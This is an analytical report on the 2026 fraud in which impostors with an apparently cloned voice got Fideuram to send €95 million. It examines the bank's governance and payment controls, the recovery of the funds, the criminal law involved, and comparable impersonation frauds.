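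No Fideuram executive is under investigation, but that doesn't show that everyone followed the rules. Prosecutors look for crimes, and an employee can break a bank's payment rules without committing one. The Bank of Italy could examine the controls separately, but the September reports don't mention such a review.

### Can a bank's chairman order a payment?

Circular 285 is the Bank of Italy's main collection of supervisory rules for banks. Under its rules on corporate governance, the chairman must be non-executive and must not perform management functions, even informally. He leads the board's discussions, makes sure directors get the information they need, and acts as a counterweight to the chief executive.

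The European Banking Authority, the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervisors, is slightly less strict. Under its 2021 guidelines on internal governance, a bank's chairman should generally be non-executive. If the chairman is allowed executive duties, the bank should protect its checks and balances, for example by appointing a senior independent director.

The Italian ban on informal management is most relevant to Fideuram. A chairman with no formal power over payments still manages the bank's funds in practice if he asks the finance director for €95 million and the money leaves. It is less clear how a supervisor would judge a single episode in which the chairman thought he was passing on a request from the head of the group.

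Under the rule, the chairman's word was not enough to authorise the payment. The finance director could treat it as a reason to start the bank's usual procedure, but the authority to pay had to come from somewhere else. Banks normally set out in writing how much money each executive can commit and which payments need approval from the chief executive or the board. The transfers may have been within the finance director's own powers, or another executive may have approved them.

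Some Italian banks' articles of association let the chairman take urgent decisions that would otherwise belong to the board, usually only if the chief executive proposes them. Nobody has reported that Molesini used such a power. If he did, and Fideuram's articles required a proposal from the chief executive, the chief executive would have had to know about the deal.

An order from Messina, the parent company's chief executive, would not have replaced Fideuram's own approval. Italian law allows a parent company to direct and coordinate its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary is a separate company with its own board and payment rules. The finance director might reasonably have replied that Molesini was only relaying Messina's order, which would explain why Fideuram wanted to pay.

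The request also took an odd route. If Intesa had needed Fideuram's money, its treasury could have contacted Fideuram's treasury, or Messina could have contacted Fideuram's chief executive. Instead, the impostor wrote to the chairman, who was not supposed to manage payments. Someone thinking about the governance rules might have noticed this, though in an emergency it wouldn't seem absurd for the head of a group to turn to a senior colleague he trusted.

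### Would a check on the payees' names have helped?

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer *verification of payee*, a service that compares the name the payer enters with the account holder's name and warns the payer before the transfer if they don't match. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires this for euro transfers between banks in the EU, so the requirement didn't apply to Fideuram's transfers to China and Hong Kong.

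It might have applied to money sent to Portugal, where investigators later found €13 million. But the reports do not make clear whether Fideuram sent that money there directly or the fraudsters moved it from another country. The EU rules also exclude payments that banks settle through systems for very large sums, which would be a natural route for a transfer of several million euros.

Another EU regulation, meant to prevent money laundering, does apply to transfers that leave the EU. Under it, the paying bank must send the payee's name and account number with the payment, but it only has to verify the details of the payer, which in this case was Fideuram itself.

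Even a worldwide name check would probably have done little to stop this fraud. Such a check is good at catching a fraudster who changes the account number on a genuine supplier's invoice, because the name on the account is then not the supplier's. At Fideuram, the false emails supplied both the company names and the accounts. If the fraudsters had opened the accounts in those companies' names, the names would have matched even though there was no deal, whether or not the companies were real.

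### Two approvals, one belief

Under *dual authorisation*, two people must approve a payment before the bank sends it. The September reports don't say whether Fideuram required this for these transfers. If it did, the requirement didn't stop them.

Dual authorisation works well against typing errors and against a dishonest employee, who would need an accomplice. It works against deception only if the second person independently checks the reason for the payment. As far as anyone has reported, the finance director didn't receive the WhatsApp message or the call. He had the chairman's word and perhaps the emails. Molesini really did want the transfers, so confirming that wouldn't have exposed the fraud.

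A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection is lost. Suppose that two people check payments, and that each of them misses a fraud of this kind 20% of the time when checking properly. If they check independently, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. Now suppose that the second person skips the check in a share *r* of cases because he trusts his colleague. The probability that both miss the fraud is then:

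0.2 × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.2)

| How often the second person relies on the first | Frauds that both miss |
|---|---|
| Never | 4% |
| 50% of the time | 12% |
| 90% of the time | 18.4% |
| Always | 20% |

In the last row, the bank's two signatures amount to only one independent check. A third signature wouldn't help if that signer also relied on the chairman.

The rule can even let more frauds through. If the first person becomes careless because he expects a colleague to catch his mistakes, he may miss 30% of frauds instead of 20%. If the colleague relies on him 90% of the time, 27.6% of frauds would get through, more than the 20% one careful person would miss alone.

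Once the fraudsters had deceived the chairman, their request came from the bank's most senior figure, which made it harder for the finance director to check it independently. To refuse, he would have had to question the chairman's judgement and, as far as he knew, hold up a deal that the head of the whole group wanted.

The €24 million fraud that Milan prosecutors are also investigating seems to have worked more directly, because the manager the fraudsters deceived is said to have authorised the payments herself, according to il Giornale. La Stampa names Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank in its headline as the other institutions hit, but the published extract doesn't make clear which bank lost which amount. It isn't clear from the reports whether someone else had to countersign the manager's payments. The Fideuram fraud was not public until September, so she couldn't have learned from press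 coverage of it. It is unknown whether Fideuram or the authorities had privately warned other banks by then.

### What a call-back, a delay or a limit would have tested

A call-back has to go to the right person. When a finance director gets an order from his chairman, calling him on a known number to confirm it is normally a sensible precaution, but at Fideuram the real Molesini would have answered and confirmed the order. The call needed to go to Messina's office or Nastasi's firm instead.

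An employee in Fideuram's treasury could also have checked the request by asking a colleague at Intesa how to book the transaction. If Fideuram pays €95 million for a deal of Intesa's, its parent normally owes it €95 million, and somebody has to record the debt and agree when Intesa will repay it. The question is routine, and asking it wouldn't have required any suspicion of the chairman or the lawyer. Since there was no deal, nobody at Intesa would have had an answer. The supposed technical obstacle might have explained why Intesa couldn't send the money, but not why its treasury had never heard of the transaction.

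Making the call-back compulsory also makes it less awkward. An executive who chooses to check a chief executive's request may seem to distrust him, but not if every payment above a certain size requires the call.

A rule that large payments to new payees must wait until the next day would have forced the false Messina to drop his deadline or argue for an exception. Molesini might also have spoken to the real Messina in the meantime. The direct cost of waiting is small, since €95 million earns about €5,200 a day at an annual interest rate of 2%. The bigger cost is that the bank would occasionally lose a genuine deal that can't wait.

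Whether a delay would have saved the money depends on what raised the alarm. If an employee noticed the payments while reviewing the day's transactions, a delay could have let the bank stop them before the money left. If a foreign bank raised a query after receiving the transfers, a delay would only have moved the query to the following day.

A payment limit caps what the bank can lose before someone else gets involved, and it means the fraudsters must also convince that person, who may not have heard the lawyer's voice. The €95 million was large compared with what the business earns, though it may have been normal for an international deal. Intesa's private banking division, which includes Fideuram, made €868 million of net profit in the first half of 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, so the transfers equalled about 20 days of the division's profit.

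A low limit on all payments would be impractical, since bank treasuries regularly send large sums to other banks. The limit would have to depend on the payee, with much tighter rules for a company the bank had never paid. It would also have to count related payments together. With a limit of €10 million per transfer, the finance director could have sent €95 million in ten transfers of €9.5 million without exceeding it.

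All of these checks are weaker if a senior person can waive them in an emergency, because the fraudsters presented their request as an emergency. The chairman would have been an especially bad choice for that power, because he was the person they had deceived and he was not supposed to manage payments.

### The alarm inside the bank

Fideuram's internal controls were triggered after the transfers, according to il Giornale. Reuters' sources said the bank quickly detected irregularities in them and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Sky TG24 writes that this happened shortly after the transfers.

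None of them identifies the person or system that noticed, or gives the number of hours. In Circular 285, "internal controls" includes checks by the staff who process transactions, monitoring by the risk and compliance departments, and reviews by internal auditors. An employee who processed the payments could have reacted the same afternoon, whereas internal auditors more often examine transactions later.

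Knowing what the irregularities were would help most. If the bank was alarmed because unfamiliar companies in Hong Kong were receiving tens of millions of euros, it had that information before it paid, and the same control could have stopped the transfers. If the warning came from something that happened afterwards, such as a foreign bank's query, the control that raised the alarm could not have prevented them.

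There is a good case that the controls worked. Il Post explains that a receiving bank may be able to block stolen money if it is told promptly and the money is still in the account. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back, so Fideuram's warning must have reached it before the fraudsters had emptied the account. The returned money is better evidence of speed than the word "quickly", which comes from unnamed sources who may have wanted to make the bank look good. More than half of the €95 million was recovered or frozen, and a slower alarm would probably have made the loss much larger.

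The interventions arguably came too late to prevent anything. Il Post reports that the fraudsters requested close to €100 million. If that isn't just the €95 million rounded up, they had received nearly everything they asked for before anyone intervened. Fideuram then depended on foreign banks to cooperate and on the thieves being slow to move the money. The Chinese bank's €40 million was a little over two-fifths of the total. The recovered share exceeds half only if it includes the €13 million in Portugal, which prosecutors had to trace and a judge froze in May.

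The controls before payment failed, since the bank sent €95 million to criminals. Judging the later controls requires the times of the individual transfers and of the alarm. If all the money left within a few hours, as Forbes Italia reports, an alarm soon afterwards was a quick reaction. But if the transfers were spread over three days, as La Stampa reports, and the alarm came only after the last one, the first payments went unquestioned for up to two days while the bank kept sending more.

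## Where did the money go, and who is being investigated?

A Chinese bank sent back more than €40 million of the €95 million, and a judge in Milan later froze €13 million that had ended up in Portugal. The fraudsters turned most or all of the rest into cryptocurrency, and investigators had not recovered it by late September. Prosecutors have one named suspect, whose identity may be false, and believe he worked with people they have not identified.

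### China, Hong Kong and Portugal

Il Giornale reports that Fideuram got the money back from China through the channels banks use to ask one another to stop or return a payment. The banks seem to have arranged this among themselves, without waiting for a court.

The reports don't mention any money recovered from Hong Kong. Reuters' sources attribute the recovery to cooperation between authorities in China, Portugal and Italy, and they may have counted Hong Kong as part of China. If they didn't, the Hong Kong accounts are an obvious place to look for the missing millions, but nobody has published how much went to each place.

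Milan prosecutors took longer to find the money in Portugal. They traced it to a bank there by working with magistrates in Lisbon through Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors in different countries cooperate. The Italian news site Open, in a story relayed by Zazoom, reports that a single current account held slightly more than €13 million.

The authorities seized the money in May, nine to fourteen weeks after the transfers, going by La Stampa's dates. Thieves are unlikely to leave €13 million in one account for that long if they can move it, so somebody had probably blocked the account before the judge signed the order. This fits Il Giornale's report, in which the prosecutors intercepted the money before the judge seized it.

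### Why the totals disagree

Newspapers agree that €95 million was taken but not on how much of it is still missing. The last column of this table is an inference about how much China would have had to return, calculated by subtracting the €13 million in Portugal from each total for recovered money.

| Account | Recovered or frozen | Missing | Implied return from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | €53 million | €36 million | €40 million |
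| il Giornale, 26 September | €59 million | €36 million | €46 million |
| La Stampa | €55.5 million (inferred) | €39.5 million | €42.5 million |

Reuters' two figures add up to €89 million, which leaves €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. The Italian reports put the Chinese money at "more than" €40 million, and €40 million plus €13 million is exactly Reuters' €53 million. Someone probably added the two numbers and dropped the "more than". The €6 million would then be money that China returned, not a further loss.

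Il Giornale's figure of €59 million equals the €95 million taken minus the €36 million missing, so the newspaper may have calculated it rather than obtained it from investigators. The figure is correct only if all the rest of the money has been recovered or frozen.

It is harder to choose between €36 million and €39.5 million. Open also gives €39.5 million, and so does a headline from the news agency ANSA. Open mentions the figure alongside details from the seizure order, which suggests that it may come from a court document. There are at least two ways in which both numbers could be correct:

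- The €36 million could be only the part that investigators know became cryptocurrency. Il Giornale and Sky TG24 both write "at least" €36 million. The other €3.5 million might be in ordinary bank accounts, or investigators might have lost track of it.
- The €39.5 million could be an older figure. If it dates from the spring, the authorities may have recovered another €3.5 million since then.

The first explanation is simpler because the second requires a recovery that nobody has reported. Either way, between 38% and 42% of the money is missing.

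### Returned money and frozen money

Fideuram does not have all of the €53 million that Reuters describes as recovered. The bank can use the money that China sent back, but the €13 million in Portugal is under a court order, and the September reports don't mention its release to the bank. Fideuram has got back between 42% and 48% of the €95 million, based on the figures in the table.

The seizure doesn't settle who owns the money. The account holder can challenge the seizure order, and victims of other frauds could claim a share if their money went into the same account. If nobody disputes Fideuram's claim, the court can return the money without waiting for a final verdict.

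According to il Giornale, Milan prosecutors returned to Massimo Moratti almost all of the money he had paid to the fake defence minister. He had lost much less than Fideuram, but his case is an encouraging precedent because it shows that victims of this kind of fraud can get their money back.

### The search for the cryptocurrency

Reuters' sources say that the missing money passed through a network of foreign accounts before the fraudsters converted it, and that investigators have not traced it. Il Giornale reports that it is now in bitcoin. Both reports could be true, because investigators may know where the money left the banking system, and even which coins it bought, without knowing who controls those coins now.

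Bitcoin transactions are public. Anyone can see coins move from one address to another, but the record doesn't contain the owners' names. The UIF (2026), the Italian financial intelligence unit that analyses reports of suspicious transactions, describes why this makes fraud hard to follow. Many cryptocurrencies can in principle be traced through their shared ledgers, but criminals have several ways to break the trail:

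- *Unhosted wallets* are controlled directly by their owner, so there is no company that investigators can ask for a name.
- Some exchanges do not check their customers' identities.
- *Mixers* pool coins from many people, which obscures whose coins are whose.
- *Bridges* move value from one blockchain to another, so investigators have to pick up the trail in a different ledger.

Nobody has reported which of these, if any, the Fideuram fraudsters used.

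Investigators are pursuing the money through letters rogatory, which are formal requests to the judicial authorities of other countries. Milan prosecutors need them because they cannot order a foreign bank or exchange to hand over customer records. Such requests often take months, while a bitcoin transfer usually takes less than an hour.

If the journalists used the term *rogatorie* precisely, at least some of the letters went outside the EU, because prosecutors in most EU countries now use a faster standard order to get evidence from one another. But Italian newspapers often use the word loosely for any request to a foreign court.

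According to il Giornale and Sky TG24, investigators hope to reach the cryptocurrency before the fraudsters convert it into ordinary money. The conversion is also one of the best chances to catch it, because an exchange that receives the coins can block the account and may know who owns it. While the coins sit in an unhosted wallet, they are almost impossible to freeze without the owner's keys. The fraudsters therefore have a reason to wait, and may not move the coins for years.

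The €36 million is the value of the stolen money when it was converted into bitcoin, and the coins may be worth a different amount today. If the price of bitcoin fell by 20% after the conversion, the coins would be worth €28.8 million, and Fideuram would not recover its full loss even if investigators found them all.

### The suspect

Il Giornale describes the suspect as a 48-year-old Israeli man, and Open gives the same age and nationality.

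Sky TG24 reports that the name in the seizure order could be fictitious. If it is, the age and nationality may also be false, since they could have come from the same papers. The name could also belong to a real person whose documents the fraudsters stole, which would make him another victim.

Il Fatto Quotidiano calls him an IT specialist in a headline listed by Zazoom. Investigators may therefore know more about him than the name on an account, but the detail could also have come from bank records, since banks ask new customers their occupation.

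Open reports that nearly €4 million of the €95 million, about 4%, is thought to have ended up with him, converted into cryptocurrency. If the figure is right, he may have taken a share of the proceeds, or others may have used his account or identity to move the money. The amount is weak evidence of who planned the fraud or made the phone call.

Open reports that the seizure order describes him as a suspect "together with persons unknown", and il Giornale writes that prosecutors are looking for the rest of the gang. Neither outlet mentions an arrest.

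A person under investigation in Italy has not necessarily been charged. A judge can also order a preventive seizure on less evidence than an arrest requires. She has to find it plausible that someone committed a crime and that the money is connected with it, but she does not have to decide who is guilty. The Portuguese order is therefore much better evidence that the €13 million came from the fraud than that the man named in it was responsible.

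Italian law usually gives prosecutors a year to investigate from the date they register a suspect, with possible extensions, and up to two years in total if they need evidence from abroad. They had registered this suspect by May 2026 at the latest, so the limit for this suspect would fall by spring 2028. They could also register new suspects, which would start a new period for each.

### Which crimes do prosecutors suspect?

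Reuters' source said the man was under investigation for computer fraud. Open instead reports aggravated fraud (*truffa aggravata*) and impersonation (*sostituzione di persona*).

Open's version fits the known facts better, because the fraudsters deceived a person. Computer fraud involves interfering with a computer system, and nobody has reported that they did so. Open also names the offences in the legal terms a court document would use.

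The two accounts may come from the same allegation. Since 2024, Italian law has treated fraud as aggravated if someone commits it remotely, using computers or telecommunications in a way that makes the people involved harder to identify. A source describing this in English could easily have called it "computer fraud". The law would also explain the word "aggravated", but Open does not specify which aggravating circumstance the prosecutors had in mind.

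The use of AI could increase the sentence. Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on AI, took effect on 10 October 2025, about four months before the fraud. It added an *aggravating circumstance* (a fact that allows a judge to impose a heavier penalty) that can apply to crimes in general, but it did not create a separate crime of fraud with AI. The circumstance applies if offenders used AI as an insidious means, or if their use of AI hindered the defence of the victim or the public, or made the consequences of the crime worse.

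A cloned voice that persuaded a banker to trust a caller seems to fit that description well. The sentence can rise by up to a third. Aggravated fraud normally carries one to five years in prison, so the maximum could reach six years and eight months. If the fraud already counted as aggravated because the offender used technology to hide, a defence lawyer might object that the court was punishing the same conduct twice.

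None of the September reports mentions prosecutors invoking the new law. To use it, prosecutors would have to prove the voice was made with AI, which is difficult without a recording or evidence from a suspect's devices. They don't need that evidence to prove fraud, because posing as Nastasi would have been just as deceptive if a human mimic had done it.

Law 132 also made it a crime to harm someone by spreading AI-generated images, videos or voices of them without their consent, if the material could pass as genuine. Nastasi could argue that the fraudsters did this to him. But lawmakers had the circulation of deepfakes in mind, and a court might decide that playing a cloned voice to one man over the phone does not count as spreading it.

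### The chairman's resignation

Molesini resigned on 12 March, officially for personal reasons. By La Stampa's dates, this was 15 to 17 days after the bank lost the money.

The timing makes a connection likely. As a rough illustration, if a bank's chairman stays for five years on average and is equally likely to leave at any time, the chance that he would happen to leave in a particular 17-day period is a little under 1%. Boards often change in the spring, when shareholders meet, so the true chance of a coincidence is higher, but still fairly low.

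The official reason could still be true. A man who has just learned that he helped criminals take €95 million from his own bank may have personal reasons to step down. He could also have resigned to spare the bank embarrassment, or because colleagues asked him to. No account of any such conversations is public.

Molesini's resignation is not evidence that he committed a crime. Fideuram is not known to have tried to recover any of the money from him, which it would have had every reason to do if it had thought he was involved.

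### Seven months without an announcement

Corriere della Sera published the story almost exactly seven months after the transfers. Fideuram had filed a criminal complaint and prosecutors had a suspect months before the article appeared.

Keeping quiet at first made sense, because publicity could have warned the fraudsters that investigators were close to the account in Portugal. Italian law also keeps many documents in a criminal inquiry secret in its early stages, although this would not have stopped Fideuram from announcing its loss.

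These reasons had weakened by the summer. The authorities had frozen the Portuguese money in May, and the people who held the cryptocurrency presumably knew that the bank wanted it back. The bank's reputation was now a more obvious reason for silence. Fideuram depends on wealthy people trusting it with their savings, and the story was embarrassing even though no client is known to have lost anything.

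The silence may also have left other banks less prepared, including the one whose manager fraudsters reportedly deceived in May.

Intesa probably had no duty to tell investors. Under EU rules, a listed company must promptly publish information likely to have a significant effect on its share price. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Half-yearly report as at 30 June 2026* (2026) puts the group's six-month net income at €5,554 million, or about €31 million a day. The missing €36 million was little more than a day's profit. Investors might have worried more about what the fraud revealed of the bank's controls, but it would be hard to show that this alone would have moved the share price much.

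### Can the loss be found in the accounts?

The most promising trace is the €38 million charge in Fideuram's half-year report. The half-year ended on 30 June, and a judge had already ordered the seizure in May, so the accounts came after the judicial case had begun, though before the news coverage. La Verità, in the extract relayed by Zazoom, writes that the fraud appeared in the accounts before it became a judicial case, which isn't quite right.

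The charge falls between the two published totals for the missing money. If it is for the fraud, it suggests that Fideuram expects to recover the €13 million frozen in Portugal, because writing that off too would have brought the charge to between €49 million and €52.5 million.

The €38 million does not clearly appear in the parent company's accounts. Intesa's private banking division recorded a €9 million loss under "other income (expenses)", compared with zero a year earlier, which might include part of the loss from the fraud. None of the division's other pre-tax lines worsened by more than €7 million.

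A €38 million charge at Fideuram could appear smaller in the division's figures if Intesa recorded some of the cost centrally or under another heading, or if income such as an insurance payment offset part of it. The €38 million might also include costs unrelated to the fraud.

A matching amount can be misleading, because a large banking group has many charges of this size and some will be close to the missing €39.5 million by chance. In the same half-year, Intesa's corporate and investment banking division recorded a loss of €40 million under "other income (expenses)", again compared with zero a year earlier. That is closer to the missing sum than Fideuram's €38 million, but the fraud took place in a different division and nothing in the figures links this loss to it.

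Intesa Sanpaolo lists fraud among its operational risks, separately from cyber security and financial crime, but this general classification would exist without the Fideuram case. At the end of 2025, the group had to hold €4,292 million of capital against all its operational risks. That is more than a hundred times the missing money, so the theft did not threaten the group's solvency.

Intesa, Fideuram, the Bank of Italy and the Milan prosecutors appear to have made no public statement about the loss between October and early December 2026. Supervisors may still have been involved, since banks report losses and incidents to them in confidence.

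The next figures to check will be in Intesa's annual disclosure on risk and capital for 2026, which will come out in 2027 and cover operational losses up to 31 December 2026. It reports on the group as a whole, so readers may be unable to pick out the Fideuram loss unless Intesa identifies it.

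## Did the cloned voice make the difference?

The cloned voice probably helped to convince Molesini, but the fraudsters might have got the money without it. Similar frauds took tens of millions of euros from companies in the 2010s, using fake emails and people who impersonated executives on the phone. Some frauds that used cloned voices have failed, in one case because the target asked a personal question. It is hard to tell how much AI improves fraudsters' chances, because companies rarely report failed attempts.

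### Similar frauds without AI

The closest precedent is a 2018 fraud on the Indian subsidiary of Maire Tecnimont, the Italian engineering group. According to IBTimes India, the subsidiary's head received emails from an account that closely resembled the one belonging to the group's chief executive, Pierroberto Folgiero. Little India's *How Chinese Hackers Pulled Off The Italian Con Job* reports that the fraudsters convinced local managers the money was for an acquisition.

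India's Economic Times reported the case in January 2019, and the story the fraudsters told was very like the one Molesini heard. They described a secret acquisition in China and said the parent company couldn't pay from Italy for regulatory reasons. On conference calls, several people posed as Folgiero, other executives and a lawyer based in Switzerland. The head of the subsidiary made three transfers to Hong Kong within a week.

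More than seven years before the Fideuram case, fraudsters were already using a foreign deal, a parent company that couldn't pay and a lawyer on the telephone. They had people play the parts. A cloned voice adds the ability to sound like someone the victim knows. It is unclear how well the Indian manager knew Folgiero's voice, so the case doesn't show whether a human impostor could have fooled someone who knew Nastasi.

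Il Giornale's figure of €18 million for Maire Tecnimont's loss is probably slightly too high. Little India reports a loss of $18.6 million, which was about €16 million at the exchange rate of late 2018. Il Giornale may have copied the dollar amount and labelled it as euros.

The group suffered another fraud the same year. According to Maire Tecnimont, criminals hacked an internal email account and tricked its Saudi subsidiary into sending $5 million to an account at the British bank NatWest. The company sued NatWest for not freezing the account, which had seen little activity and no payments of that size before. The High Court in London dismissed the claim in 2022. The Indian fraud reportedly needed only a lookalike email address, not a hacked account.

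Banks have also lost large sums this way. In January 2016 the Belgian bank Crelan disclosed a fraud that cost it more than €70 million, which the press described as CEO fraud. That is less than the €95 million taken from Fideuram but about twice what Fideuram is still missing.

The Sisal case is less useful. Il Giornale mentions a loss of €5.5 million, but that figure doesn't show how the fraudsters persuaded anyone or whether the company recovered the money.

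### Cases with faked faces and voices

In the Hong Kong fraud of 2024, the fraudsters used AI to fake a video meeting. The victim was Arup, a British engineering firm, which confirmed this in May 2024, although Il Post describes it as a financial institution. After the meeting, an employee sent HK$200 million, or about $25 million, in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so the employee probably couldn't have talked much with the people on the screen. He discovered the fraud when he later checked with head office.

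The 2025 calls in the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, are especially informative because some of the people who refused to pay are known. Massimo Moratti, the former president of the football club Inter, made two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. Investigators traced and blocked all of the money. Moratti said his immediate complaint made this easier.

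L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* names nine people or families whom the callers contacted, including Moratti, the designer Giorgio Armani and the owners of the arms manufacturer Beretta, and reports that there were many others. Only Moratti is known to have paid, so the callers' known success rate was at most one in nine. The Beretta family and several others immediately suspected a scam.

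This doesn't mean that a cloned voice works less than 11% of the time. Some callers posed as the minister's staff, so not everyone heard an imitation of Crosetto. Anyone who paid and was too embarrassed to complain would also be missing from the count. But several people did resist a fraud that used a convincing voice and phone numbers that looked like the ministry's.

The ransom story is older than voice cloning too. From 2015, fraudsters posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. One of them wore a silicone mask of Le Drian on video calls. They took about €55 million this way, far more than the fraudsters who used AI took from Moratti. A Paris court convicted their leader, Gilbert Chikli, in 2020.

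A failed attempt to defraud Ferrari in 2024 resembles the Fideuram fraud more closely. According to Bloomberg, an executive received WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition that appeared to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice, including his southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

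The question worked because a voice clone copies how a person sounds, not what he remembers. Molesini could in principle have asked the fake Nastasi about something he had once discussed with the real one. But the Ferrari executive was already suspicious and had a recent conversation with Vigna to ask about. How often Molesini and Nastasi spoke is unknown.

### The two other Milan banks

Milan prosecutors are also investigating frauds of about €24 million and €2 million against two other banks. Il Giornale writes that voice cloning was central to both, but there is reason to doubt this for the €24 million fraud.

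Businessonline.it's *Altre 2 banche sono state truffate per 26 mln* (2026) reports that, in that case, a manager authorised transactions of more than €23.8 million in May after receiving messages from an email account that seemed to belong to an employee of her own bank. The article cautions that not every source says a cloned voice was used in each of the frauds.

The evidence for an email is therefore stronger than the evidence for a cloned voice. Il Giornale describes the two inquiries in one sentence and may have applied a detail from one to the other. The fraudsters could also have used both methods, as they reportedly did at Fideuram. If they used only email, they took €24 million from a bank in 2026 without a cloned voice, which would be strong evidence that this kind of fraud still doesn't require AI.

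Corriere della Sera names the bank as Banca Ifis in a headline relayed by Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram le frodi digitali in crescita del 76%* (2026). La Stampa also names Banca Ifis, so by elimination the cooperative bank in La Stampa's headline would be the one that lost about €2 million. But on 29 September Businessonline.it treated the identification as unconfirmed, writing that no official source had named the bank.

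Banca Ifis (2026) didn't mention a fraud in the half-year results it published on 4 August, although an unrecovered loss of €24 million would have been large compared with the group's pre-tax profit of €13.2 million. The bank could have recovered much of the money by then, or included the loss under a broader heading. The newspapers could also have named the wrong bank.

Some of the money from the larger fraud turned up in Barcelona after passing through Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain, and a judge ordered its seizure. The authorities recovered part of the €2 million in Croatia. According to Businessonline.it, news reports disagree on how much of the €24 million the authorities blocked.

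Prosecutors had not linked the three inquiries as of 26 September. Money from both Fideuram and the €24 million fraud went through Hong Kong, but this is weak evidence of a connection because many international frauds use accounts there. Barbara Benzi is working on both the Fideuram case and the smaller fraud, so she is well placed to notice if the same people were behind both.

| Case | Year | Who was impersonated | Channel | Money sent | Recovery | AI |
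|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maire Tecnimont, India | 2018 | Chief executive, a lawyer and others | Email, conference calls | $18.6 million | None reported | None reported |
| Maire Tecnimont, Saudi Arabia | 2018 | Someone inside the company | Hacked email account | $5 million | Unclear | None reported |
| Sisal | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | €5.5 million | Unclear | None reported |
| Arup, Hong Kong | 2024 | Finance chief | Message, video meeting | About $25 million | None reported | Faked video |
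| Ferrari | 2024 | Chief executive | WhatsApp, phone call | Nothing | Not needed | Reported voice clone |
| Massimo Moratti | 2025 | Defence minister | Phone calls | Nearly €1 million | All blocked | Reported voice clone |
| Fideuram | 2026 | Intesa's chief executive and a lawyer | WhatsApp, phone call, emails | €95 million | €53–59 million recovered or frozen | Reported voice clone |
| Bank reported to be Banca Ifis | 2026 | A bank employee | Email, possibly a call | About €24 million | Part, in Barcelona | Accounts differ |
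| Smaller Milan case | 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | About €2 million | Part, in Croatia | Reported voice clone |

The size of the losses is weak evidence of whether AI made a difference. Fideuram lost more than the others, but a bank's treasury can send €95 million, while Moratti was paying with his own money. Two engineering companies lost similar sums, Arup to a fraud that used AI and Maire Tecnimont's Indian subsidiary to one that apparently didn't.

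Recovery seems to depend more on speed and on the receiving bank than on how the fraudsters deceived the victim. Moratti complained immediately, and investigators found his money in one account. The Economic Times reported that in the Indian case, the money was gone within minutes of each transfer.

### The argument that the voice mattered

People who think the voice was decisive can point to the Arup employee, who was suspicious of the first message and paid only after he saw familiar faces in a fake meeting. The meeting seems to have turned his probable refusal into a payment. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because the employee, the company and the supposed transaction were the same before and after the meeting.

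Molesini may have gone through something similar. He too received a written request, heard someone he thought he knew, and then arranged the payment. A careful person might well have wanted to speak to somebody before sending €95 million, and the listening experiments suggest that many people would have trusted the voice.

Nobody has reported that Molesini doubted the WhatsApp message. If he already believed it, the call may only have told him which lawyer would send the documents. The order of events doesn't show whether the voice changed his mind or confirmed what he already thought.

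The fraudsters presumably cloned the voice because they believed it would help. But cloning a voice is cheap, so they could have thought it worth doing even for a small improvement in their chances.

Without a cloned voice, the fraudsters could still have made the call, for example by inventing a lawyer supposedly from a well-known firm. Molesini might have accepted that, since senior bankers often deal with lawyers they don't know, but he would have been more likely to check.

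### The argument that payment controls mattered more

The opposing view is that this was an old type of fraud and that the bank's controls decided the outcome. The Indian and Belgian cases support the claim that the fraud is old. The argument about controls is that the money could have been safe even if Molesini was fooled. If someone at Fideuram had contacted Intesa through a known channel before paying, the quality of the cloned voice would have made no difference.

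There is some official evidence that controls help. UIF's *Operatività connessa con truffe, frodi agevolate dalla tecnologia, money muling* (2026), a notice that Italy's financial intelligence unit sent to banks in June, reports good results from limiting transfers and requiring advance authorisation, especially for customers with large balances. It gives no figures, and it concerns customers' accounts rather than a bank's own treasury. Such controls should also help a treasury, though treasuries need to make large payments much more often.

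The loss doesn't by itself show that Fideuram's controls were unusually weak, because any payment that reaches a criminal has passed through a bank's controls. To judge that, we would need to know how Fideuram's rules compared with those of other private banks, and whether its staff followed them. The controls also depended partly on Molesini's judgement. If the voice made him more certain, he may have been more insistent, and his colleagues may have found it harder to question the request.

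Both arguments can be right, because the fraud could work only if the chairman was persuaded and the bank would pay at his request. A calculation with invented numbers shows why dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% makes little sense.

Suppose that fraudsters persuade 60% of chairmen if they use a familiar voice and 30% if they use an unfamiliar one. Suppose also that anyone who would believe the unfamiliar voice would believe the familiar one too. The share of successful deceptions that needed the clone is then:

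1 − (success rate without the clone ÷ success rate with it) = 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 50%

Now suppose that a bank pays in 90% of cases once its chairman believes the story, but in only 9% if it must first check with the parent company. By the same formula, the missing check was necessary for 1 − 0.09/0.9 = 90% of the losses. The two shares add up to 140%, because many of the losses needed both the clone and the missing check.

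The result for the voice depends heavily on how well the fraud would work without it:

| Chairmen persuaded without the clone | Successful deceptions that needed the clone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 3% | 95% |

Nobody has measured the number in the left-hand column. The head of Tecnimont's Indian subsidiary believed impostors who apparently had no AI, which suggests that the number isn't tiny, but the Arup employee was suspicious at first, so it may not be close to 60% either.

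On this evidence, Molesini might plausibly have refused without the familiar voice, but a compulsory check with Intesa would have been a more reliable way to prevent the loss. Such a check works against a clone, a human mimic or a forged email, while better detection of AI speech would have helped only against the clone.

### What the failed attempts would show

Large frauds have succeeded without AI, but the known cases aren't enough to work out whether AI makes success more likely. That would require knowing how many frauds were attempted, as well as how many succeeded.

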